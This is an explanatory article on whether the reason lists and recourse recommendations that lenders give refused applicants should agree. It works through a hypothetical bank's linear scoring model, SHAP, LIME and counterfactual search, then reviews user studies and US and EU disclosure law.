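# Consistency between feature-importance explanations and recourse recommendations for the same automated decision

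## How importance scores and recommended changes are produced

Banks, employers and insurers use statistical models to make decisions about people, and a person a model turns down may receive two explanations. One is a *reason list*, the few factors that most affected the result. (A factor, or feature, is a piece of information about a person that the model uses, such as income or length of credit history.) The other is a *recourse recommendation*, advice on what to change to get a different decision. Firms usually compute the two by separate methods, and they can include different factors. *Consistency* means agreement between the reason list and the recommendation on which factors matter and in which direction they should move. Researchers disagree about how much consistency a refused person should expect.

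A hypothetical loan applicant earns $3,800 a month, has three years of credit history and has used half the limit on their cards. The bank refuses the loan and cites length of credit history and card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use) in its letter. The applicant then finds a recommendation on the bank's website to earn $2,000 more a month, although income does not appear in the letter. Both the reasons and the recommendation are correctly calculated from the same model.

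### The bank's model

The bank scores every applicant with one formula:

score = I + 4Y − 0.5U

I is monthly income in hundreds of dollars, Y is years of credit history and U is card utilisation in percent. The bank lends to anyone who scores 45 or more.

| Factor | Applicant | Average person | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($100s a month) | 38 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Credit history (years) | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
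| Card utilisation (%) | 50 | 40 | 25 | −0.5 |

The average person scores 40 + 48 − 20 = 68. The applicant scores 38 + 12 − 25 = 25, which is 43 points below the average person and 20 points below the pass mark. Importance scores divide the 43-point gap among the features, whereas a recommendation has to add the 20 points the applicant needs to pass.

Anyone can read the weights off a formula this short. Many lenders use models that are harder to read, such as large collections of decision trees, which *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes as widespread in finance. Analysts explain these models with *post-hoc methods*, which query a finished model without changing it. SHAP and LIME are two of the most popular.

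### SHAP

An importance score, also called a feature attribution, measures how much a factor contributed to the model's output for one person. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their scores, called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's gains among its members. SHAP treats the factors as the members and the model's output as the gain.

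The calculation starts from complete ignorance about the applicant, when the best guess at the score is the average, 68. The analyst then reveals the applicant's values one at a time and notes how far the expected score moves. Three years of history takes it from 68 to 32, utilisation of 50 percent takes it to 27, and the income figure takes it to 25. In most models the size of each step depends on what the analyst has already revealed, so the analyst goes through every possible order and averages each factor's steps. With n factors, the importance score of factor i is

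φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. With three factors, it is one third when S is empty or contains both of the other factors, and one sixth when S contains just one.

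The bank's formula gives the same steps in any order because each factor adds its points regardless of the others. Order would matter if the bank also deducted 10 points from anyone with both a history under five years and utilisation above 45 percent. In a comparison with the average person, who avoids this penalty, the 10 points would be assigned to whichever of the two factors the analyst revealed later. Averaging over the orders would split the points equally, leaving history at −41 and utilisation at −10.

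Importance scores of this kind always add up to the gap between the person's output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive scheme has this property together with two others: a missing factor scores zero, and a factor's score does not fall if a change to the model makes its contribution larger. (They call that last condition "consistency", a use of the word that has nothing to do with reason lists and recommendations.)

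For a linear model, one that multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds the results, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula shrinks to the weight times the factor's distance from its average, provided the factors vary independently. For the applicant:

- history: 4 × (3 − 12) = −36
- utilisation: −0.5 × (50 − 40) = −5
- income: 1 × (38 − 40) = −2

These add up to −43, and the top two entries are the reasons in the letter. More complicated models take more computation, since the number of sets S doubles with every extra factor. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the usual approximations, including sampling the sets, fitting a weighted regression, and using shortcuts for particular types of model.

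### The choice of reference data

All of this depends on the people the analyst chooses to supply the missing values, called the *reference data*, background data or baseline. Albini and colleagues list the common choices: everyone in the model's training data, only those with a different recorded outcome, or only those for whom the model gives a different decision. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), writing as members of Wells Fargo's model-risk staff, describe how a bank might choose and use a baseline. They compare each refused applicant with a single accepted reference point and divide the difference between the two outputs among the factors. They report that common practice puts that point at or near the maximum value of every factor, but they think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable.

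US rules give lenders considerable choice in how they compare applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows lenders to identify those reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

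The choice of comparison group can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the invented applicant is compared with people who only just pass and whose credit files are nearly as young. On average, they earn $4,800 a month, have four years of history and use 38 percent of their limit, which gives them 45 points. The importance scores are now −10 for income, −6 for utilisation and −4 for history, the reverse of the earlier order, although the applicant and model are the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a comparable switch in simulated credit records. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt, and 53 percent utilisation. Delinquency was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of near-passing applicants. Revolving credit became the leading reason when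 the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27 percent. The earlier scores of −36, −5 and −2 therefore depend on the comparison group as well as the applicant, and a lender that chooses a different group can end up giving different reasons in its letter.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complex to describe as a whole may be approximately linear near a single case. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many altered copies of the person's record and runs the model on each. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width set by the analyst. A form of regression that drops weak factors then selects a few, and an ordinary weighted regression on those gives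 each a coefficient, which is its importance score. With 5,000 copies and a model of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

A coefficient's meaning depends on how the analyst alters the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues treat each factor as a switch, present or absent. If "absent" stands for the average person's value, a plain fit to the bank's formula returns −36, −5 and −2 again. If the analyst varies the values themselves, the fit returns the formula's own weights. On a common scale of points per standard deviation, these weights are 24 for history, 15 for income and −12.5 for utilisation, so income now ranks above utilisation. Two reasonable ways of scoring importance would therefore put different second reasons in the letter, even before any change is recommended.

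LIME generates its copies at random, so repeated runs can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Nair and colleagues object that LIME's straight-line fit holds only near the case being explained, while a refused applicant and the accepted applicant used for comparison may be far apart.

### The search for a counterfactual

A *counterfactual* is an altered version of the person's data for which the model gives a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan that they would have got with an income of £45,000. Any refusal has many counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*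 (2026) gives the standard definition, which selects the closest input with a different outcome.

Wachter and colleagues find it by running something like the training of a model with the roles exchanged. In training, the computer adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit known cases. Here the weights stay put and the computer adjusts the person's data, looking for the altered record x′ that minimises

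λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record and y′ is the output the person wants, so the expression before the plus sign is a penalty for missing the target. For the applicant it begins at λ × (25 − 45)², or 400λ. After the plus sign comes the distance between the altered record and the true one. While λ is small, staying close to the truth matters more than reaching 45, and the search stops short. The analyst raises λ and solves again until the output is near enough to the target. Several runs from random starting points guard against a poor solution, and they yield alternative counterfactuals as a by-product.

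This expression does not include the average person. The important choice is the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among people, and adding up the absolute values. Without the division, the answer depends on units. Suppose the applicant needs either 5 more years of history or $2,000 more income. If income is measured in hundreds of dollars, the raise is 20 units and history looks nearer, but if it is measured in thousands, the raise is 2 units and income looks nearer. Adding absolute values instead of squares tends to concentrate the change in a few factors.

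With the standard deviation as the yardstick, one deviation of history is worth 4 × 6 = 24 points to the applicant, one of income 15 and one of utilisation 12.5. Any of three single changes closes the 20-point gap:

| Change | Size | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| History from 3 to 8 years | 5 years | 0.83 |
| Income from $3,800 to $5,800 a month | $2,000 | 1.33 |
| Utilisation from 50% to 10% | 40 percentage points | 1.6 |

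The nearest counterfactual is therefore five more years of credit history. Under a squared distance, it would combine about three more years, $470 more a month and utilisation about 6.5 points lower.

Wachter and colleagues' test on law-school data illustrates how much the counterfactual depends on d. Their model predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and they searched for changes that would raise a weak prediction to the average. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Plain squared distance gave a counterfactual grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual scale, and an exam score of 28.9. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 3.4 and 33.4 instead. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white.

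### From counterfactual to recourse

That last result may be valuable as evidence of discrimination. It is useless as advice. A recourse recommendation is a counterfactual limited to changes the person can make, and Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write the limit into the problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

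Here a is the set of changes and A(x) contains every set of changes open to this person. An *actionable* factor is one that the person can change, unlike age, which is immutable. Some factors can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The changes must now result in approval, whereas Wachter and colleagues used a penalty for falling short of it. For linear models, the solver can either return the easiest action or prove that none exists. Ustun and colleagues audited models trained on data about 30,000 credit card customers and traced the cases without recourse to a factor recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. A lender could restore recourse by recording recent defaults instead.

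Listing the limits on how each factor can change is a separate task. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give examples for a lender: late payments come in whole numbers, a savings balance requires a savings account, and a customer ages by a year for every year added to their account history. The last limit applies to the invented applicant, who would have to wait five years to add five years of history, so the bank treats history as unchangeable. Of the remaining changes, the one to income is the smallest, at 1.33 deviations against 1.6 for utilisation, so the website recommends changing income, the factor that ranked last by importance.

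The figure of 1.33 is only a rough guide, because cost is meant to capture effort and a count of standard deviations captures it poorly. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population, and in one version, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th. By default they assume that all factors are equally hard to change, though an expert can override this. A modest override would change the recommendation here. If one standard deviation of income takes more than 1.2 times the effort of one standard deviation of utilisation, the recommendation becomes to pay down the cards, which matches the second reason in the letter. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this problem of scale as a general weakness of explanations that highlight factors, since they rely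 on the spread of the training data to make unlike factors comparable. They also rely on the assumption that a change in a recorded value corresponds to something a person can do.

### Why firms compute the two separately

The CFPB commentary requires American lenders to disclose all the principal reasons for a refusal and to draw them from factors the system actually scored. It adds that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not require lenders to tell applicants what would change the result. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically comply by scoring each factor's importance with SHAP or LIME and listing the highest-scoring factors in the letter, which requires only the model and some reference data.

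To produce a recommendation, someone must also specify the limits on how each factor can change and how difficult the change would be. Recommendations also reveal exact thresholds, and Ustun and colleagues expect some model owners to withhold recommendations for fear that outsiders will reconstruct the model. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that consumer-facing applications of explanation methods were still rare.

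A bank could connect importance scores to recommended changes by using the nearest counterfactual as the reference point for the scores. Nair and colleagues considered this and agreed that this point is the most favourable to the applicant, but they saw two difficulties. The boundary between acceptance and refusal is itself estimated from data, and a reference point that changes with every applicant is hard to explain to several customers at once. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) note that researchers largely study the two methods independently.

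### Three ways to measure consistency

*Overlap* is the share of the recommended factors that are also among the top few by importance. There may be none. In a hiring example from Greene and colleagues, adding the programming language Python to a CV would win the candidate an interview, yet Python ranks below other factors in the SHAP scores. For the loan applicant, overlap is zero because the letter lists history and utilisation, while the website recommends changing income. Overlap also depends on how many top factors are counted. If the letter gave three reasons, it would list every factor in the model, so overlap would be complete.

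*Agreement on direction* is hard to establish from importance scores alone, because they don't show whether a factor should be raised or lowered. Albini and colleagues construct two people with similar scores, one of whom must increase the leading factor and the other decrease it. American refusal letters don't have to give a direction either; the CFPB allows "length of residence" where a lender might have written that the period was too short. An analyst can infer a direction by checking whether the person is above or below the reference value. The applicant's income is below average and the recommendation is to raise it, so the two agree. If the applicant had earned $4,200, income would have scored +2, which counts in their favour, but the website would still have recommended earning $1,600 more.

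Recommended changes can go in the wrong direction even when importance scores play no part in producing them. Ustun and colleagues computed a set of options for a 28-year-old, treating every factor as changeable except age and number of dependants. One option includes increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

*Reversal* tests whether changing the factors on the reason list would bring approval, regardless of the recommendation. Mothilal and colleagues search for counterfactuals in which only chosen factors are allowed to change. Cheon and colleagues change one factor at a time, within the limits on what the person can do. A factor passes their test, and is called *responsive*, if the person can get the wanted decision by changing that factor alone. The applicant's history fails because they cannot change it, but utilisation passes because cutting it to 10 percent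 raises the score to exactly 45. The letter therefore lists a factor that could get the applicant the loan, even though the letter and the recommendation have no factors in common. But an applicant would have trouble working out the necessary change from the letter. Someone who learns that their utilisation counted against them and cuts it to the average person's 40 percent gains 5 points and remains 15 short.

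## The view that advice should address the main reasons

The refused applicant's letter cites credit history and card utilisation, while a website recommends a higher income. There is no mistake, but many people in that position would reasonably suspect one, because in ordinary life a reason for refusal usually implies a remedy. If a landlord turns down a tenant over a dog and then advises them to find a guarantor, either the dog was never the problem or the advice is useless. People who want the two explanations to match hold automated decisions to the same standard.

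In its strict form, this view requires the recommended factor to appear on the reason list. For the applicant, that would rule out the $2,000 raise and leave cutting utilisation from 50 to 10 percent, which is a larger change (1.6 standard deviations instead of 1.33). A milder form lets the bank recommend something else if it explains why. The bank could say in one sentence that a short credit history counted most against the applicant, but only time can lengthen it, so the advice is about something else. The strict form is a problem when nobody can change the main reasons. If the letter had listed only credit history, the only matching advice would have been to wait five years.

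### Why people expect a reason to come with a remedy

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have learned about the explanations people give each other. People rarely want to hear every cause. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect a short answer that gives the causes that matter. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which each remark should be relevant to the one before.

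These habits all favour advice that matches the stated reasons. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. A good answer identifies a difference between this application and one that would have passed, and that difference is an obvious thing to work on. In conversation, people also assume that advice given alongside a reason addresses that reason. When a doctor mentions high blood pressure and recommends less salt, the patient understands that cutting salt is meant to help with the blood pressure. Because the bank cited only two factors and left out income, the applicant will naturally conclude that their income was good enough. The website's advice then contradicts that conclusion, even though the bank never stated it.

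The philosopher James Woodward makes a related connection between causal explanation and control in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argues that explaining an outcome means showing what changes would have made it different, and he allows for changes that no human could carry out. His account therefore links reasons more closely to counterfactuals, such as the one in which the applicant has eight years of history, than to advice.

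Recourse researchers make a version of this argument too. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) opens with a 28-year-old professional whose loan application was denied by an automated system, and holds that helping her means explaining both why she was denied and how she could get the loan. According to the survey, a recommendation always provides an explanation, though the reverse isn't necessarily true. Someone who learns that $2,000 more a month would have secured the loan also learns something about why they didn't get it. If recommendations do explain decisions, the applicant has received two explanations of the same refusal with no factor in common. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, go further and propose that people affected by a decision have a primary need for explanations they can act on. By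 that standard, a letter that lists credit history first already fails to meet the applicant's need.

### When explanations contradict each other

A mismatch can also do harm. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort the ways in which explanations of automated decisions go wrong. They separate misleading explanations, where the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation misrepresents the model, from contradictory ones, where every piece of information is faithful to an accurate model and the pieces still conflict. They divide contradictions by where the conflict arises:

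- *Competing* explanations conflict within a single answer. A method that offers several recommendations at once may suggest alternatives that pull in different directions.
- *Unstable* explanations come from the same method and differ when they ought to agree, for example between two nearly identical people or between two runs on one person.
- *Incompatible* explanations come from different methods applied to the same case, or from one method with different settings.

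The applicant's letter and recommendation are closest to the incompatible type. Bove and colleagues attribute this type to the lack of an agreed definition of a good explanation. Each method formalises a different idea of what a good explanation is, so two methods can disagree while both work as intended. Bove and colleagues cite user studies in which such disagreements confused people and lowered their trust, sometimes so much that they rejected the system. Most of the cases they discuss involve methods of the same kind, such as SHAP and LIME. A reason list and a recommendation contradict each other only if the reader takes them as answers to the same question, though a refused applicant may well do so.

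Bove and colleagues also warn that a firm can exploit the disagreement by picking whichever explanation suits it. A bank that doesn't want to reveal how heavily it weighs credit history has an incentive to try different methods until one suits it. Requiring reasons and advice to agree would reduce that freedom, since the bank could no longer choose each on its own. But the bank could still settle on its advice first and then look for a comparison group that produces the same factors as reasons. When the applicant was compared with people who only just pass and have similarly young files, income ranked first. A letter based on that comparison would match the website, but the applicant still wouldn't know that the bank gives four points for every year of credit history.

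### What people said when they saw both

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) report in *There Is Not Enough Information* that people seem to expect recommendations to concern the most important factors. In their online experiment, 397 people each read about two home-loan applicants whom a model had rejected. One group learned only of the refusal. A second also saw the factors the model used, with the applicant's values. A third saw all this plus a ranking of the factors by importance, and a fourth also saw three counterfactuals, each changing one factor just enough to win approval. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how adequate the information was and how trustworthy the system seemed.

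| Information shown | Adequacy of information | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Factors added | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Importance ranking added | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Counterfactuals added | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The counterfactuals statistically significantly raised ratings of adequacy but did not significantly raise trust. They also didn't match the ranking. Credit history ranked first, but the researchers drew the counterfactuals from five factors that a panel of 20 colleagues had judged most open to change, and credit history was not among them. One of the five, loan length, ranked ninth out of eleven. People in the fourth group saw advice that skipped the main reason, yet they found the information more adequate than people who saw only the reasons did. The experiment had no fifth group with matching advice, so matching counterfactuals might have raised the ratings further.

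The evidence that people want a match comes from written comments. One participant wrote, "It seems odd that loan amount term is placed so low", given that changing it would have brought approval. Schoeffer and colleagues report similar hints from "some" participants but give no number. Participants more often questioned whether following the counterfactuals would do any good. About a fifth of the comments on the counterfactuals raised this doubt, especially where the changes involved a co-applicant's income or the property's location. One person objected that such factors don't affect whether someone can repay a debt. These participants were comparing the advice mainly with their own idea of what a lender should consider, rather than with the importance ranking. In the user study for *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool for exploring recommendations, people who imagined themselves as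 rejected loan applicants likewise disliked recommendations that seemed counterintuitive.

The comments also indicate that people ask why a loan was refused before they ask what to do about it. In the group that knew only of the refusal, people asked why the company had refused the loan in 37 percent of responses and what the applicant could do about it in 6 percent. Some people still asked why after seeing the factors and the ranking, but nobody in the group with counterfactuals did. This fits the survey's claim that a recommendation also serves as an explanation. It also suggests why readers might see a mismatch. If they take "a shorter loan would have been approved" as the reason for the refusal, the ranking looks like a competing reason.

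All of these people were judging somebody else's refusal. Their average age was under 26, and nearly half were students. Someone who needs the money might care much more about the remedy.

### Advice that people follow and reasons that people accept

For *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, then researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing debts. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, including education, job title, hours of telework and use of LinkedIn. About two weeks later, each received a rejection and five recommendations based on their own profile.

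The researchers tested the assumption behind the search for the nearest counterfactual, that people prefer small changes. They used 4,057 profiles collected beforehand. Each participant received five recommendations. One changed as few facts as possible, another made the smallest total change, and the other three were random. Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and on whether they would carry it out. After removing recommendations that participants considered impossible for them, the researchers had 1,738 ratings.

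People were most willing to act on a recommendation when the changes were smallest. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off (p < 0.001 for both measures of distance, the number of altered facts and the total size of the alterations). Their acceptance of the recommendation as an explanation had no detectable relation to either measure (p = 1.00 for the number and p = 0.35 for the total size).

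The participants' comments suggest a possible reason. One participant, whose recommendation was to telework two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest mark as an explanation. Another, who was told to get a university degree instead of a junior college one, asked "That's it?" A third, whose ten recommended changes included rising from employee to company president, gave the top mark and remarked that the careers were too different. People seem to have looked for a cause in proportion to the result, so they found the refusal arbitrary when the difference was trivial and deserved when it was huge. These are selected comments, however, and the average could be flat because people reacted in opposite ways. Tominaga and colleagues found that ratings varied a good deal between people.

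The strict demand of the match view assumes that the same factors can serve as both the reason and the advice. The split between the two ratings fits poorly with that assumption. Participants rated the recommendations that were easiest to follow no better than the others as explanations, and some rejected them as explanations precisely because they were so easy.

The experiment cannot show whether advice should address the real reason for a decision, because none of its advice did. The imaginary lender had one secret rule, to reject any loan above a quarter of annual income. A participant earning ¥4.5 million who asked for ¥1.5 million would have needed to earn ¥6 million, a third more. The recommendations were based on profiles of people who earned enough, but the researchers deliberately left income out because it would have appeared in every recommendation and they wanted to study other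 changes too. Participants therefore rated advice about job titles and telework, and could not have known that none of it addressed the lender's only criterion, income.

A later paper, *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), addresses relevance more directly. In its analysis of data from a loan experiment, recommendations were more acceptable when they left irrelevant factors unchanged, especially when participants themselves had identified those factors as irrelevant. This again suggests that people judge recommendations by their own beliefs about lending.

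### The effect of first impressions

The same researchers then ran a second car-loan experiment, with 534 participants, to study how people's initial attitude to the decision affects their response to recommendations. People who objected to the decision at the outset found the recommendations less reasonable and less feasible, and ended up with a more negative view of the decision. The full account is in Japanese (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026, *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*), and NTT (2025) summarises it in English.

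Some participants changed their minds. Participants reported that acceptance improved when a recommendation seemed to justify the outcome, clarify the criteria for the decision, propose feasible actions, or take account of fairness and real-world circumstances. People expect a reason to justify the outcome and clarify the criteria, and they expect advice to propose feasible actions. A recommendation that addressed the main reason and was within the person's power would do all three. This is the best support these experiments give the match view.

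This support is still indirect. The researchers recorded whether people *felt* that a recommendation clarified the criteria, but didn't assign people to recommendations that did or didn't clarify them. Whether people accepted or resented the decision may have affected how clear they found the recommendation. Advice can also give a false impression of the criteria. In the earlier experiment, the participant told to become company president took a career gap as a convincing reason for a refusal that had nothing to do with careers.

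None of these experiments varied the match between the recommendation and the reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues varied the amount of information, the 362-person experiment varied the distance of the change, and the 750-person experiment that NTT (2026) describes varied how many recommendations people saw and how much those recommendations differed. A direct test would give refused people the same recommendation and vary only whether the recommended factor appeared among the reasons. Researchers could do this without deceiving anyone, because changing the comparison group lets the invented bank truthfully list either history and utilisation or income and utilisation. If the advice in both cases is to earn more, any difference in how people react would come from the match or from what they think of the particular factors listed.

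### Causes and ways out

Psychologists have found that people readily distinguish what caused an accident from what could have prevented it. Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, had people read about a man who was on his way home when a drunk driver hit him. When asked what caused the crash, people tended to blame the other driver. When asked how it could have been avoided, they tended to mention something the victim controlled, such as his route. Mandel and Lehman concluded that people look for causes among the things that generally make such an outcome more likely, and for ways to prevent it among those the person could have controlled.

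People who give both answers about a car crash don't feel that they have contradicted themselves. The loan applicant's two explanations differ in a similar way. A short credit history most distinguishes the applicant from other people, while income is something the applicant might be able to change. If people make this distinction unprompted about a crash, they can presumably follow it in a bank's letter.

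The comparison has limits. People in the accident studies answered two clearly worded questions themselves and knew which answer belonged to which. A refused applicant receives two sets of factors from a bank and may not be told what question either set answers. The accident was also caused by someone other than the victim, whereas both of the bank's documents describe the applicant's own record. Because the bank made the decision itself, its advice can seem evasive even if it is sound.

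People also do not always separate what caused an outcome from what would have prevented it. In *Mental Simulation of Causality* (1989), Wells and Gavanski told people about a woman who dies of an allergic reaction to a dish that her boss ordered for her. People judged the boss's choice to be more of a cause when the other dish he had considered would have been safe, and so would have prevented her death, than when it contained the same ingredient. If the same holds for the loan, income would seem more like a cause of the refusal once the applicant knows that a raise would have reversed it.

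The psychological findings therefore fit the milder demand better than the strict one. People can accept a reason and a remedy that involve different factors if they can tell which is which.

### What US law requires

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, and Congress hoped the reasons would be useful. According to a 1976 passage of legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, consumers would benefit from learning, for example, that a lender refused them because they had recently moved to the area, had changed jobs or were overextended. Each of these reasons suggests something the consumer can do, though for the first two it is mostly to wait.

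The rules that followed put accuracy first. Under the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, even when the applicant will struggle to see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, the lender must disclose that fact, even if the applicant can do little about it.

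A lender therefore can't replace the factors that weighed most with factors that are easier to change. If the bank determines its reasons by comparing the applicant with everyone, the letter has to include history. The bank could add income as a third reason to match the recommendation, but income accounts for only 2 of the 43 points separating the applicant from the average, so calling it a principal reason would be hard to justify.

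It is unclear whether a lender could rely on the comparison group that put income first. That group consisted of people who barely pass and have young credit files, so it is narrower than either group the commentary approves. Whether it is acceptable would depend on how often its results differed from those of the approved methods. A bank that chose it because it made the letters match the website would give others reason to check for such differences.

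The commentary neither requires nor forbids advice, but in two situations it comes close to combining advice with reasons. If an application is incomplete, the lender may send a notice of incompleteness instead of a refusal, and the applicant can fix the problem by supplying the missing information. A lender may also combine a refusal with a counteroffer, which gives the applicant another way to borrow without changing anything about themselves.

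US law can even give one person two different lists of reasons. When a credit score contributed to a refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the commentary, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the lender's separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. The credit score and the lender's decision are different outputs, so their main factors can differ. An applicant who also receives a recommendation could receive three different sets of factors, all accurate.

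The ABA Banking Journal reported that in 2022 the CFPB issued a circular telling lenders they may not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the agency's sample form is not enough if that reason doesn't accurately describe the refusal. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a batch of 67 documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

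The withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars left in place the duty to give accurate principal reasons, because that duty comes from the Act, the regulation and the official commentary, which the Federal Reserve lists as amended with effect from 18 July 2025. The commentary bans leaving out a principal reason and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. The agency also said that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", as quoted in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* by America's Credit Unions, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

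### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

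The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court connected this right to the right to contest an automated decision, which a person can hardly exercise without knowing how the decision was made. Companies that invoke trade secrets must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

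The Court also suggested that a company might adequately explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it allows a counterfactual to serve as a reason. It does not require the company to give advice. The invented bank could follow this suggestion by truthfully telling the applicant that eight years of history instead of three would have led to approval, even though the applicant can do nothing with that information.

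The judgment doesn't require a ranked list of factors, so European companies have more freedom than American lenders in how they present their reasons. That freedom probably doesn't extend to mentioning only the factors an applicant can change. An explanation that covered income and utilisation but omitted credit history, the factor with the largest effect on the applicant's score, would poorly describe the principles actually applied. It would also make the decision harder to contest if, for instance, the bank had the wrong date for the applicant's first account.

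Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right for people affected by decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems used to score individuals' credit. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". These words point to the factors that mattered most, whether or not anyone can change them, and the article doesn't mention advice. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so for many refused borrowers the data protection rules will take precedence.

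Under the Act's original timetable, people could use Article 86 from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses such as credit scoring, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from them, so it is debatable whether a refused borrower can already rely on it.

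On either side of the Atlantic, then, the bank may leave the mismatch between its letter and its website unexplained.

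## The view that the two explanations answer different questions

A loan officer could defend the mismatch by saying that the letter gives the reasons the applicant scored so far below other people, while the website gives the easiest way for this applicant to reach 45 points. Similarly, a doctor can blame a bad knee on an old injury and recommend swimming without being inconsistent. People who hold this view think a mismatch can be correct, and they can prove it for a linear model.

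### The arithmetic of a mismatch

In a linear model, the importance score of factor i is its weight times its distance from the reference value:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)

The recommendation starts from the shortfall g, the points the person still needs, which is 20 for the applicant. Closing it with factor i alone takes a change of g / |wᵢ| units. If each unit costs the person cᵢ in effort, the total cost is

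g × cᵢ / |wᵢ|

The factor that takes the least effort is therefore the one with the most weight per unit of effort, |wᵢ| / cᵢ, among those the person can change far enough. Splitting the change between several factors doesn't help if the total effort is the sum of the efforts for each factor, because effort spent on any other factor earns fewer points.

Neither ranking determines the other, even in a simple model, because the two formulas share only the weight. An analyst can put the importance scores in any order by choosing the reference values, without changing the recourse advice. The order of the advice depends instead on how hard each feature is assumed to be to change, which has no effect on the scores.

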